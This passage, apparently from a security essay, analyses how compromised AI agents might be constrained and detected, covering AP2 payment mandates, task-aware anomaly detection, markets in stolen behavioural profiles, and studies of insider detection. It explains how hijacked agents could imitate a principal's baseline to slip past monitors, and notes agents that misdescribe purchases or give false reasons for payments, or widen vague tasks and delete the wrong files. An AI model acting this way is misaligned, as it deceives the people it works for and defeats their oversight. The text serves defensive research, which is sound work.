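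3. **Shopping.** The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout.
4. **Closing.** The agent creates "closed" mandates for that exact checkout and signs them with its own key.
5. **Payment check.** The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, compares the closed Payment Mandate with the user's limits. If it complies, the provider issues a payment token.
6. **Purchase check.** The merchant compares the checkout with the user's other limits and starts the payment. Its payment processor verifies that the token belongs to this checkout.
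7. **Receipts.** The merchant and the processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

If the user is present, the agent fills the cart and then the user approves the checkout, so open mandates are unnecessary.

Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. On 28 April, FIDO Alliance (2026) announced work on "verifiable user instructions", which would let people authorize agents through phishing-resistant mechanisms, so that agents carry out only approved actions. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a related framework it developed with Google. According to the alliance, the framework combines the consumer's verified identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record.

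Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, explains that AP2 standardizes how users give permission, while Verifiable Intent lets banks, card networks and merchants verify that permission without relying on one company's private logs. Fraud and dispute teams could then determine what the user authorized and whether the transaction stayed within those limits. The alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the specifications as still under development. Some shops can already advertise support for AP2 mandates through UCP, a protocol for agents that shop online.

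### A mandate for one pair of shoes

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. Suppose the limit is €100 and the user leaves the agent to watch the price. The signed mandates allow one pair of a particular model in the user's size, in red or blue, from one named shop, for at most €99.99 on one card. They expire after a week.

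These limits are all among the ones in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* and AP2's *Payment Mandate*. If the merchant and credential provider apply them as written, they produce the following results:

| Attempted purchase | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Red pair for €89 | Allowed | Meets every limit |
| Blue pair for €89, although the user slightly prefers red | Allowed | The mandate accepts both colors |
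| Red pair for €105 | Blocked | Too expensive |
| Two pairs for €90 in total | Blocked | Wrong quantity |
| Red pair for €80 and socks for €10 | Blocked | The mandate doesn't include socks |
| A different model for €60 | Blocked | Wrong product |
| Red pair for €89 from another shop | Blocked | Wrong merchant and payee |
| Red pair for €95 plus €7 delivery | Blocked | The total is €102 |
| Red pair for €89, sent to a thief's address | Allowed by these limits | No limit covers the address |
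| A second red pair in a separate order | Depends on record-keeping | The first order may have used up the mandate |

The order with the delivery charge is a false block, since the user might have accepted €102. The order to the thief's address passes even though it is a theft. Neither mandate page lists a limit on the delivery address, though AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limits. The shop could also require an address the customer has used before, which would reintroduce a behavioral check.

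AP2 forbids the agent to present a mandate again unless the previous attempt failed, but a compromised agent could ignore that rule and place a second order. To prevent this, the credential provider has to record which mandates it has already honored. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* reports a similar gap in an earlier pilot, where a duplicate of a legitimate payment passed because the fixed permissions did not track how often the agent had paid.

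Even so, the mandate greatly reduces what an attacker can gain. If the credential provider keeps good records, the attacker gets at most one pair of shoes, no matter how well the compromised agent imitates its principal.

### Tasks that are hard to specify

The shoe purchase is easy to describe in advance, but much delegated work is not. A researcher who asks an agent to find out why a simulation failed doesn't know which files will matter. Li leaves open how users should set limits for exploratory work, and how much the security results would depend on the method they choose.

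If the limits are too narrow, the agent can't do its job. *Permission Denied* (2026), which benchmarks coding agents under security policies, checks for this by replaying a known solution to each task under the strictest policy. If that solution fails, the researchers try to write one that complies. Some policies forbid an action the task requires, so no agent could complete the task without breaking them.

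A hijacked agent can do harm without exceeding its limits if those limits are broad. A mandate to keep an office supplied for up to €2,000 a month would let it spend that amount every month on useless goods from an approved supplier. Vague instructions are risky even without an attacker. Li, Li and Li (2026) warn in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* that agents may widen an unclear task themselves and delete the wrong files or message the wrong people.

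Another option is to judge each action against the user's stated goal, as AlignmentCheck does, instead of listing the permitted actions beforehand. Jia's Task Shield, from 2024, checks whether every instruction and tool call contributes to that goal. With GPT-4o, now an old model, it cut the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark to 2.07%. Judging actions by the goal suits exploratory work better than a fixed list, but it replaces a firm limit with a judgment that may be wrong. For example, if the goal is to find out why a job failed, reading a neighboring project's data might well seem to contribute.

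### Confirmation by the user

The agent could also start with narrow access and ask for more when it needs it. AP2 does this for purchases by letting a merchant or credential provider return an error that brings the user back to approve the final order. A quick question to the user would solve the problem of the shoes that cost €102 with delivery.

A principal who has approved thousands of correct payments will probably not examine the next one closely. The accounts agent in the earlier example makes ten payments a day, so if each one needed approval, its principal would approve 2,500 in a year of 250 working days, nearly all of them correct. Asking for approval only for new payees would be much less tiring, but it would miss a false invoice from an existing supplier.

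Confirmation also depends on what the user sees. In AP2, the agent drafts the mandates and must repeat back to the user what it thinks it should buy. A compromised agent could describe one purchase in the conversation and put another in the draft. The trusted surface guards against this by showing the user the text it is about to sign.

The trusted surface can't protect the user completely. When the user approves a purchase in advance, the agent supplies both the product ID, which the merchant uses to match the product, and the title, which the user reads. The trusted surface would need to verify that the two refer to the same product. The risk is lower when the user approves a finished checkout, because the merchant has already signed the product details. AP2 also lets the agent's provider run the trusted surface and sign with its own key, in which case merchants have to trust the provider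 to keep the surface separate from the agent.

An agent can also describe a request accurately but give a false reason for it. It might report that a supplier has changed banks and ask the principal to approve the new account. The screen would show the payee and amount accurately, but the principal could still approve a theft. To catch the lie, the principal would have to contact the supplier directly.

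### A narrower baseline for detection

A declared task can also make anomaly detection more accurate. An account's baseline mixes together everything the account is used for. If $P(t)$ is the share of sessions devoted to task $t$, the probability of seeing behavior $x$ in a session is

$$P(x)=\sum_t P(t)\,P(x \mid t).$$

Behavior that is very unusual for the current task may be common for the account. Suppose half of a researcher's sessions concern project A and half concern project B. The agent reads project B's data in every session on B and, for legitimate reasons, in 2% of sessions on A. An alarm at every such read would be useless because it would go off in 51% of all sessions. A detector that knows the task can limit alarms to reads of project B's data during sessions on A. It would still catch every hijacked session on A that reads project B's data, with a false-alarm rate of 2% for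 sessions on A.

The disadvantage is that each task has a shorter history. An account with 300 past sessions spread evenly over 30 kinds of task has ten of each. An event that never occurred in those ten could still have a probability of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Grouping similar tasks gives the detector more data but widens the baseline again.

The detector also has to get the task from a source that the attacker doesn't control. If the agent declares its own task after reading a planted instruction, it can declare one that makes the theft look normal. The principal's request, recorded before the agent reads anything else, is much safer. Payment Mandates have an optional field for risk signals that the trusted surface collects at approval, so a fraud detector could use information about the user's session as well as the agent's later behavior.

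Firm limits can give the detector more evidence or less, depending on how the system enforces them. A refused request for project B is a useful warning if the system logs it. In some of Baig and colleagues' trials, however, the tools gave the agent no valid way to request another hotel's data, so the log recorded no attempts. This design prevented that kind of misuse through the tools, but it also removed a sign that the agent had been hijacked. A hijacked agent might still misuse the access it had.

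## Can an attacker obtain and reproduce the principal's baseline?

To imitate a principal, an attacker needs data about the principal's habits and a way to reproduce them. Criminals have long needed the same two things to get past login checks at banks and websites. Research on account takeover, in which an attacker gains control of a customer's account, therefore gives some idea of how hard both are to get.

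### How a website scores a login

Many websites use risk-based authentication, which asks for extra proof at login only when the login looks unusual for that user. The website compares signals such as the network address, location, browser and time of day with the user's past logins. Companies rarely publish how they do this. Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, carried out the first public evaluation of such a system, using data from LinkedIn. Their score estimates how much better an attack explains a login than legitimate use does:

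$$g_u(x)=\left(\prod_{k=1}^{d}\frac{p(A\mid x^k)\,p(x^k)}{p(x^k\mid u,L)}\right)\frac{p(u\mid A)}{p(u\mid L)}$$

Here $u$ is the user, $x^k$ is the value of signal $k$, $A$ is an attack, and $L$ is a legitimate login. The term $p(A\mid x^k)$ is the value's reputation, which is bad for a network address with a history of abuse. The other two terms in the product measure how common the value is among all logins and among this user's logins. The last fraction compares how often attackers target the user with how often the user logs in.

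The website sets two thresholds. It accepts a login that scores below the lower one and refuses a login that scores above the upper one. If the score falls between them, the website issues a challenge, such as a code sent to the user's phone or email.

Suppose Alice makes 60% of her logins from her home network and 90% with one browser version. Across the whole site, that network accounts for 0.01% of logins and that browser for 5%. An attacker's network and browser are just as common across the site, but Alice has never used them. The system still has to give them some probability for her, say 0.001% and 0.1%. Leaving out reputation and the last fraction, the scores are:

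| Login | Network | Browser | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice at home | 0.00017 | 0.056 | 0.000009 |
| Attacker who has copied nothing | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Attacker who has copied her browser | 10 | 0.056 | 0.56 |
| Attacker with her browser and network | 0.00017 | 0.056 | 0.000009 |

Copying the browser cuts the attacker's score by a factor of 900. An attacker who also uses Alice's network gets exactly her score.

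The formula assumes that attackers choose their network and browser without knowing the victim's. Freeman and colleagues consider this reasonable for indiscriminate attacks, but the assumption fails for an attacker who has studied Alice. If the attacker reproduces her logins perfectly, the signals provide no evidence about which of them is logging in, as in the earlier case of zero total variation.

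### Detection of better-informed attackers

Freeman and colleagues built their prototype from six months of login history and only two signals, network address and browser. They tested it on logins from the following six months, including about 300,000 legitimate ones, and allowed it to flag 10% of those. In the simulated attacks, every attacker had the right password.

| Attacker | What else the attacker knew or did | Detection rate |
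|---|---|---|
| Password only | Nothing | About 100% |
| Simulated botnet | Varied its addresses and browsers | 99% |
| Researcher | Knew the victim's country | 99% |
| Phisher | Knew the victim's browser and country | 74% |
| Real hijacked accounts | Unknown | 77% |

The real hijackers had got past LinkedIn's existing defenses. A simple rule that flags logins from a new country would have caught only about 7% of them.

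When Freeman and colleagues gave every address and browser the same reputation, their prototype's detection rate for phishers fell from 74% to 19%. The prototype had caught phishers mostly because their addresses had bad records, and much less because they departed from the victim's habits. An attacker who acts through an agent on its usual server doesn't use an address with a bad record.

Deployed systems may be less sensitive than the prototype. *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (Makowski and Pöhn, 2023) tested Google, Amazon and Facebook and found that several kinds of unusual login rarely triggered a challenge. Google's response also depended on how the tester had created the account. The test accounts were new and fictitious, so the services may treat established customers differently.

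Some services also use a browser fingerprint, a combination of features such as installed fonts, to help recognize a device. Lin, Ilia and colleagues (2022), in *Phish in Sheep's Clothing*, found that copied fingerprints defeated this check at 10 of 16 services. The copies failed only at some services that required a network address the victim had used before.

### Markets in stolen profiles

Criminals can buy this data instead of collecting it themselves. Campobasso and Allodi (2020), in *Impersonation-as-a-Service*, studied an invite-only Russian market that listed about 262,000 profiles of people with malware-infected computers. A profile could include passwords, cookies, answers to security questions and data for reproducing the victim's browser fingerprint. The average price was $7.83. The market could update a profile when the victim changed passwords or software, as long as the malware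 remained on the computer.

According to Campobasso and Allodi, the malware also collected behavioral data, such as browsing history and how victims interacted with websites. It is unclear how close this data came to a baseline. Profiles contained an average of only 0.06 fingerprints taken directly from a victim's device, and the market otherwise offered fingerprints generated from the stolen data. For ethical reasons the researchers bought no profiles, so they couldn't test how well one worked. The profiles were designed to get a buyer through a login. A bank could still compare the buyer's payments with the customer's past ones.

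The market removed a profile from its listings when someone bought it, so researchers could count sales by tracking removals. *Know Your Cybercriminal* (Campobasso and Allodi, 2023) sampled new listings over 161 days, monitored each for up to six days, and estimated that the market sold up to about 700 profiles a day for a daily total of up to $4,000, or roughly $6 each. Most of the profiles on offer were European, but buyers disproportionately chose North American ones and those with access to cryptocurrency accounts.

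The researchers gave the market a pseudonym, but The Record's *Genesis Market gang tries to sell platform after FBI disruption* identifies it as Genesis Market. It had offered data from more than 1.5 million computers since 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Marketplace Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. When police seized its public websites in April 2023, data from over 460,000 devices was on sale, according to the World Economic Forum's *How Operation Cookie Monster took down a major dark web marketplace* (2023). The dark-web version stayed online, and in June its apparent operators advertised the business for sale. Campobasso told The Record that he expected similar platforms to follow.

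The supply of stolen data has kept growing. Infostealers are malware that copies passwords, cookies and other data. The security company Flashpoint counted 7.4 million infected devices in the first half of 2026, 27% more than in the previous six months (Muncaster, 2026, *Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months*).

Sellers have also made it easier to find a particular victim. SC Media's *Underground services offer targeted credential searches from infostealer data* (2026) describes brokers who search stolen data for a chosen company or type of account, although buyers often get invalid or duplicated passwords. *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (Markovic, 2026) describes a market that adds a profile of each computer's owner, including where they work and which of their accounts are worth buying. One listing offered data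 from a computer at a Canadian eye clinic for $10, with 11 saved passwords, 574 cookies and a note that the computer was probably at the front desk. Hudson Rock, the security company that found the market, matched some of the data to computers infected within the previous 24 hours, but could not verify the operator's claim to hold tens of millions of logs.

These descriptions help a buyer choose a victim, but they contain much less information than a baseline. A buyer who knows that a computer belongs to a receptionist still doesn't know which patient files the receptionist opens on a normal Tuesday.

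Stolen access to an AI service may reveal more, since an account can hold a record of what its owner has asked an assistant to do. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reports that the identity company Okta found 555 tokens that were probably for AI services, and 24 working keys to such services, in one batch of data stolen from 5,871 computers. Not all of the tokens were still valid, but a valid token often lets a thief bypass the second authentication factor. Google's Chrome browser now supports tokens tied to one device, like the key-bound agent tokens described earlier.

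### Forgeries with and without the target's data

*Robustness of keystroke-dynamics based biometrics against synthetic forgeries* (Stefan, Shu and Yao, 2012) tested imitators who had plenty of data, but none from the target. Twenty people typed short strings such as web and email addresses, 35 times each. A classifier learned to recognize each person from how long they held each key and paused between keys. It wrongly accepted other participants' typing about 4.2% of the time.

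The researchers then wrote two programs that forged a target's typing from the timings of the other 19 people. The classifier accepted only about 1.5% of these forgeries. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because the second covered only ten targets and three strings. Still, typing averaged from other people was a poor copy of any one person's. The programs were also simple and could not reproduce some features of human typing.

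Stefan and colleagues assumed that nobody had recorded the target's own typing. Liebald and colleagues' mouse-movement script used some of the target's own data and almost always defeated their ordinary detector. The studies used different signals and detectors, but the contrast suggests that having the target's own data matters more than having a lot of data about people in general.

Real account takeovers fit this explanation. Campobasso and Allodi's 2020 study cites research that found attacks using profile information from phishing pages were 40 times as likely to succeed as attacks using leaked passwords. Part of that difference may instead arise because victims are less likely to have changed a recently phished password than one that leaked years ago.

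None of these imitators was a language model, and copying someone's typing rhythm is a different task from predicting which invoices they pay early or how they answer an unexpected request. A convincing test would give a model one person's records up to a certain date, have it produce the following month's actions, and check whether a detector trained on the same person could tell those actions from the real ones. Acting like a typical accountant wouldn't be enough, just as typical typing didn't fool the keystroke classifier.

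### Malware on the victim's own device

Some criminals operate the victim's device instead of copying it. IntelFusions' *Android trojan runs the fraud from your own phone* (2026) describes ToxicPanda 2.0, malware that lets a criminal make transfers from the victim's phone. The device fingerprint, network location and banking session are genuine, so checking them doesn't reveal the fraud. The victim must first install the malware from outside Google's app store.

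The criminal's use of the phone may still look unusual. ThreatFabric's *New Android Malware Herodotus Mimics Human Behaviour to Evade Detection* (2025) describes malware that tries to make its input look human. According to Cyber Security News, this imitation is aimed at simple timing checks, and systems that model the individual customer can still identify anomalies. The article gives no detection rate, but its claim is consistent with the keystroke study, where human-like typing was not enough to pass as a particular person.

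AI has also begun to operate victims' phones. *New Android malware uses AI to take over your phone* (The News International, 2026) reports on RatHat, malware in which an AI assistant decides where to tap and scroll instead of following a fixed script. RatHat steals bank logins, authentication codes and screen-lock PINs, according to *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs* (Arntz, 2026). Finding the right button on an unfamiliar screen requires no knowledge of the phone's owner, so RatHat is not evidence that AI can pass for the victim.

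### What a compromised agent can learn

A compromised agent combines two advantages that account thieves usually have to obtain separately, the victim's own data and a position inside the usual session. An agent that handles someone's office work can typically read much of the following:

| Source | What it can reveal | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Contacts, writing style, how the principal dealt with past problems | Anything agreed by phone or in person |
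| Calendar | Working hours, travel, regular meetings | Unscheduled work |
| Past orders | Suppliers, usual amounts, time between orders | Why the principal placed each order |
| The agent's own action history | Which tools it uses, how often and in what order | The detector's features and thresholds |

The action history is especially useful for imitating the agent's own baseline. The accounts agent in the earlier examples takes 200 actions a day, or 50,000 in a year of 250 working days. If 5% of them are payments and the actions are independent, an attacker could estimate that share to within about 0.2 percentage points from a year's log, but only to within about 3 points from a single day's. The careful attacker in the earlier calculation raised payments from 5% to 5.44% of actions. With the full year's log, the error in their estimate of the normal share would be smaller than the 0.44-point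 increase they wanted to hide.

A long record also exposes habits that a phishing page can't capture. Freeman and colleagues distinguish signals that an attacker can copy after observing one login, such as the browser, from those that require several, such as the time between logins. A year of login records gives an attacker both kinds. In the LinkedIn tests, users with longer histories were better protected against phishers, who had copied only one of their sessions. That protection would disappear if the attacker could read the whole history.

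How much an attacker learns about the principal's baseline depends on how they compromised the agent. Someone who copies a token can download whatever data the token gives access to and study it elsewhere. Someone who alters the agent's software may be able to watch the agent work for months. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page may never see the principal's data, and would then have to rely on the agent to look up what is normal.

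A hijacked agent has less to imitate because it can keep doing its real job. If it already drafts the principal's mail, a baseline built from the principal's recent writing partly describes the agent's own writing, so the agent may match it without special effort.

The principal can make imitation harder by restricting what the agent can read. An agent that starts each job without memory of earlier ones and can't open its own logs has no action history to copy. Access to one supplier's messages reveals much less than access to the whole mailbox. These restrictions also make the agent less useful, since it may need past messages to do its job well.

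A service that uses risk-based authentication has to send the extra challenge somewhere the agent can't reach, such as a separate device that only the principal uses. A code sent by email stops a thief who has only the password, but an agent with access to the mailbox can read the code.

### Which signals survive delegation

Some signals no longer reflect the principal once an agent takes over the work, even if nobody has attacked the agent. Agents that call tools directly produce no typing or mouse movement, while those that work through a browser produce clicks that reflect their software, which many other customers may also use. The principal's location matters little when the agent runs in a data center.

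These signals become useful again when the principal approves something in person. A bank could check that the approval came from the customer's own phone, in a likely place, with familiar typing. This would help against an agent that forged the approval, but not against one that had misled the principal about the payment.

Other signals describe the agent, and their value depends on the route of attack:

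| Signal | Token used from another machine | Agent hijacked in its usual session |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's machine, network and session | Strong, unless the attacker can reproduce them | None, because they are genuine |
| Mix and order of actions | Useful until the attacker learns the agent's routine | Weak if the agent continues its normal work |
| New payee, recipient or file | Useful if the attack needs one | Useful if the attack needs one |
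| What the agent read before acting | Unavailable for the attacker's own software | Useful if the company keeps the record |
| Outside records, such as proof of delivery | Useful if the attacker can't alter them | Useful if the attacker can't alter them |

The mix and order of actions should lose their usefulness for detection fastest as attackers get better data, because the agent's own history reveals them. Outside records should stay useful longer, because reading the principal's data doesn't let the attacker control them. A new payee falls between the two as a signal, because an attacker who knows which payees look normal may still need to pay someone else.

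## Does doing harm force a departure from the baseline?

People who expect misuse to leave a trace assume that the harmful step itself will look unusual in the logs, however well the attacker imitates the principal. This assumption is much more likely to hold for some harms than for others.

### Four harms compared

The accounts agent from the earlier examples reads about 140 invoices a day, updates the ledger and makes ten payments. If an attacker controlled it, it could do any of the following:

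| Harm | What has to change in the log | Does the exception for actions that never occur in normal work apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the attacker's account | The payee | Yes, if the principal has forbidden new payees. Otherwise a new payee is only rare |
| Export all the company's old invoices at once | The amount of data | Only if the agent never exports anything, or a rule caps the amount |
| Leak a file that the principal often reads | Nothing about the reading, but perhaps the recipient | Not to the reading. It applies to the sending if normal work never uses that channel |
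| Change a figure in a document | Nothing, if the agent edits such documents anyway | No |

A fraudulent payment has to reach an account the attacker can collect from, which is difficult if the company pays only a fixed list of payees. But if the company takes on a new supplier every week, the attacker's account looks like another new supplier, and an attacker who is already a supplier doesn't need to add a payee.

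A bulk export differs from normal work only in degree, so a detector can slow it but not prevent it. Suppose the agent reads 140 current invoices a day for its job, and the company has 10,000 old ones. Reading all the old invoices in one afternoon would equal 71 days of normal reading. If the agent read only 10% more than usual, or 14 extra invoices a day, it would need 714 working days, nearly three years. However, the detector protects only the old invoices, because the agent could leak the current ones without reading anything extra.

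If opening the file is normal behavior, a detector can catch the attacker only by how the file is sent. It may flag a message to an unknown address but miss a leak inside a routine request to a language model.

Small changes are the hardest to detect. If the agent alters a supplier's bank details in the ledger, it makes one edit of a kind it makes every day, and nothing has to leave the company. The unusual event may come weeks later, when a colleague pays the supplier and the money goes to a new account. The detector would then flag the colleague, because the payment is in the colleague's log. To catch the edit itself, the company would need to check it against an outside record, such as the supplier's signed contract.

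### HBEE's simulated insider

*HBEE* (Ferrel, 2026) tests whether a careful insider leaves a trace. Each run simulates a company of 100 employees, all played by the same language model. In each of 100 rounds, every employee reads recent messages in a few chat channels, posts one message and may name a colleague as suspicious. From round 30, one employee, the insider, has instructions to steal data covertly. In some runs the instructions also call for caution and restraint. Ferrel ran five set-ups 20 times each, and 95 of the 100 runs were valid.

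The software ranked employees by how suspicious they seemed. Insiders without instructions to be cautious had a median rank of 51 out of 100, which is what chance would produce. Colleagues also suspected insiders less than they suspected innocent employees. At round 60, nobody suspected the median insider, while two colleagues suspected the median innocent employee. Ferrel had registered the opposite prediction before running the study, so the pattern didn't come from searching the data afterwards. The paper concludes that a cautious insider becomes less visible than an innocent colleague, and that systems in which suspicion spreads among colleagues may be counterproductive.

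The data don't support that conclusion. The comparison pools 40 insiders, only half of whom had instructions to be cautious, so it doesn't show that caution caused the result. The innocent employees came from separate runs without an insider, not from the insiders' companies. In all of these runs, employees couldn't see whom their colleagues suspected. Ferrel also ran simulations in which suspicion could spread, but left them out of this comparison.

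Ferrel acknowledges a more basic problem, which is that the ranking never beat chance even against insiders who had no instructions to hide, so there was almost no detection for caution to reduce. Ferrel also reports that caution made no detectable difference to the insider's rank, counting a difference of up to five places as none. With all usable runs included, the average differences were about one place and five places, but the 95% intervals ran from roughly −16 to +10 and from −16 to +6. Caution could therefore have moved the insider by ten places or more in this simulation without the study detecting it. Many of the insiders may also not have been visibly cautious. Ferrel rated samples of their messages, and only 17 of the 40 runs with cautious insiders passed, largely because a scripted crisis at round 50 forced every employee to write in a fixed format.

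The simulated company also failed the study's realism check. Ferrel measured how unevenly people communicated with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when contact is spread equally and approaches 1 when a few people or pairs account for nearly all of it. The simulation scored 0.21 and a set of real emails from the energy company Enron scored 0.73, a difference of 0.52 when the study had allowed 0.10. Ferrel points out that the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap is large, and Ferrel makes no claim about real organizations.

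The study's most serious limitation on this question is that there was nothing to steal. The employees only posted messages, and the log recorded details such as the channel, the message length and the employee's stated intent. An insider could follow the instructions for the whole run without opening a file or sending any data out. An actual theft would have added records that this simulation doesn't contain, so at best the study tests whether an intention to steal affects how someone chats with colleagues.

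### Simulated companies with fuller logs

*Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) simulates a game developer, an investment firm and a medical institution, each with 20 employees played by language models. For a simulated month, the employees planned their days, held meetings, wrote emails and worked on files, each on a separate virtual computer. Some also carried out attacks, which they fitted into their schedules while keeping up their ordinary duties. The 15 kinds of attack included theft of source files and sabotage. The logs cover logins, email, browsing, files, network traffic and operating system activity.

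Five security experts rated samples of these logs 4.20 out of 5 for realism. They gave 4.25 to logs from a contest between student teams and 1.78 to CERT, the synthetic dataset that most research on insiders has used. Yu and colleagues then trained four existing detectors on each dataset. The table gives their F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Detector | Game developer | Investment firm | Medical institution | CERT |
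|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Convolutional network | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Graph network | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| DS-IID, a hybrid neural network | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

All four detectors did worse on the more realistic data. The attackers may have hidden among their ordinary duties, or ordinary work in these companies may have been more varied. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Yu and colleagues infer that insiders are better concealed in finance, but the average score there was only about 0.02 lower than in the other two companies. The paper reports results by company and not by type of attack, so it isn't clear whether the detectors missed the quiet thefts or the noisy ones.

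Unlike a baseline, these detectors also trained on labeled examples of attacks, so they could learn what these particular attackers did. This advantage carried over poorly when Yu and colleagues trained the detectors on CERT and tested them on the new data. Three of the four flagged every case. Their alarms were correct 30% of the time because 30% of the test cases were malicious, a far higher share than a real company would expect.

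*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) makes it easier to see whom detectors miss. A fixed program decides every event in a simulated company over 51 days, and language models only word the messages and documents. Ten other language models then serve as detectors. They refer an employee for investigation after finding at least two suspicious signals within a week, and then reach a verdict.

| Employee | What happened | Result |
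|---|---|---|
| Jordan, careless | Left a secret key in a code submission | The two-signal rule excluded this case |
| Tasha, disgruntled | Wrote resentful messages, worked odd hours and read other departments' tickets | All ten models caught her |
| Jax, malicious | Copied files over several days, emailed data to a private address and tricked Chris by phone to get into his account | All ten models caught him |
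| Chris, innocent | Jax used his login | Eight of the ten models blamed him |

Jordan did a single harmful thing. Many companies would not investigate a case like this because they require several signals first, since single signals produce too many false alarms. Flynt's software has a separate scan for exposed passwords and keys, but the main results exclude it. A compromised agent that makes one bad payment would look more like Jordan than like Jax, and no equivalent scan exists for a payment that is wrong only because nobody asked for it.

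The perfect score on Tasha and Jax is little evidence about whether harm forces a departure, because Flynt wrote the departures into the data. The program added the odd hours and strange devices, and in many cases the log explicitly labeled a device as new or an address as unusual. The test is still useful, but it measures how well the models connect and interpret these signals.

Chris's case is more informative. The two models that cleared him, Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, compared the suspicious session with his usual ones. The suspicious session came from a Mac on a home network and used a typed code, whereas Chris normally approved logins on his phone. His own work had also continued as usual that day. If Jax had hijacked an agent that already worked for Chris, the device and session would have been the usual ones, so the evidence that cleared Chris would have been missing and investigators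 could easily have blamed him.

### Tests on system activity graphs

Some detectors monitor what programs do on a computer. The operating system records which program read which file or opened which connection, and the detector joins these records into a provenance graph, where programs, files and connections are points and the actions between them are lines.

*SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of this field, notes that in one earlier study imitation evaded every detector evaluated without changing what the attack achieved. The imitation added normal-looking activity around the attack. This worked against detectors that judge a large part of the graph at once, because enough normal activity can outweigh a few bad actions. Several newer detectors that judge each program, file or action by itself have held up much better under the same test.

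One of them comes from Yan, An and colleagues (2026), in *ProvAgent*. It gives each item in the graph an identity, which is the name of the program or file or the number of the network port. A neural network turns the item's behavior into a list of numbers, $z$, and learns to give similar lists to items with the same identity. For each identity $c$, the detector then calculates the average of the normal examples, $\mu_c$, and a radius $R_c$ that contains nearly all of them (98% in the best setting). An item that claims identity $c$ raises an alarm if

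$$\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert > R_c \quad\text{or}\quad c^*\neq c,$$

where $c^*$ is the identity whose average is closest to the observed behavior. A program called nginx, for example, should behave like a web server. If it starts searching through files, its behavior may be closer to that of a search tool called find, and the detector reports the mismatch.

Added activity doesn't help the attacker much because, even if it is normal for a computer, it isn't normal for the compromised program. A web server that also does some of what text editors and backup tools do looks less like other web servers.

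Yan and colleagues altered one dataset with the published imitation method and found that detection stayed stable, but at a low level. The detector had flagged only 19 of 72 malicious items in the original version of that dataset, along with 1,941 of about 268,000 harmless ones. A team of language models then followed up the alarms and, using the better-value model, DeepSeek-V3.2, raised the number of known signs of attack found from 7 to 16 out of 22, so a few good leads can expose much of an intrusion.

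The test didn't include an attacker who imitates the compromised program's usual behavior. The added activity was normal in general, but it wasn't chosen to match that program. A web server that sends a confidential page to the wrong visitor is still doing what web servers normally do. An AI agent can do a wider range of harm within its normal behavior, because one program reads files, calls tools and sends messages all day under a single name. Even in a simpler case, the detector confused mv, which moves files, with sleep, which only waits, because the two make nearly identical requests to the operating system. Reading an invoice to pay it and reading it to leak it could look just as similar.

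In *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026), Yang, Xu and colleagues give each item three scores, for its attributes, its position in the graph and its interactions. Seven combinations of these scores vote on whether to raise an alarm. Under the same imitation test, their detector still caught everything it had caught before, but it raised slightly more false alarms because some of the added activity was itself out of place. They caution that the test was built for detectors that judge whole graphs, and that nobody has yet designed an evasion for detectors like theirs. *Incorporating Gradients to Rules* (2024) reports a similar result for a detector that applies adjustable rules to individual events.

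Yang and colleagues' ordinary results may be better evidence than the imitation test on whether doing harm requires departing from the baseline. Across six datasets, their detector flagged only 149 of 491 malicious items (30%), but it flagged at least one in 13 of the 14 attacks, with 37 false alarms in total. People who expect harm to leave a trace would predict this pattern, because an attack can be detected from one step even if most of its steps go unnoticed.

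The result depends on the attack having many steps, though. These attacks involved about 35 malicious items each. If each step had an independent 30% chance of raising an alarm, a ten-step attack would raise at least one 97% of the time, compared with 30% for a one-step attack. Intruders usually have to break in, gain privileges and install tools before they can steal anything. A compromised agent already has its access and tools, so it can skip many of the steps that expose other intruders.

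Detectors of this kind also need records that the attacker can't change. Heinzl and Nissl checked 38 papers on such detectors and found that 28 either assumed the recorded evidence was trustworthy or put tampering out of scope. That assumption may be reasonable when the operating system keeps the log, but not when an altered agent writes its own.

### The Drift and Binance thefts

In August 2025, attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chatbot from the company Salesloft. Drift's customers had connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025), the attackers exported large volumes of data from many companies between 8 and 18 August and searched it for passwords and access keys. They deleted their query jobs, but this did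 not affect the logs.

This was close to the easiest case for behavioral detection. The attackers used the tokens from their own machines and made bulk exports, and Google published network addresses and client software names that other victims could look for in their logs. But the thefts continued for about ten days, until Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. The harm forced a departure from the baseline that appeared in the logs, but that didn't stop the exports in time. Such a trace helps prevent harm only if somebody keeps a baseline for the connected software as well as for the staff, and acts on the alarm before the export finishes.

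The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 is closer to the case of a hijacked agent. The attackers took about $6.3 billion, and The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation found months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

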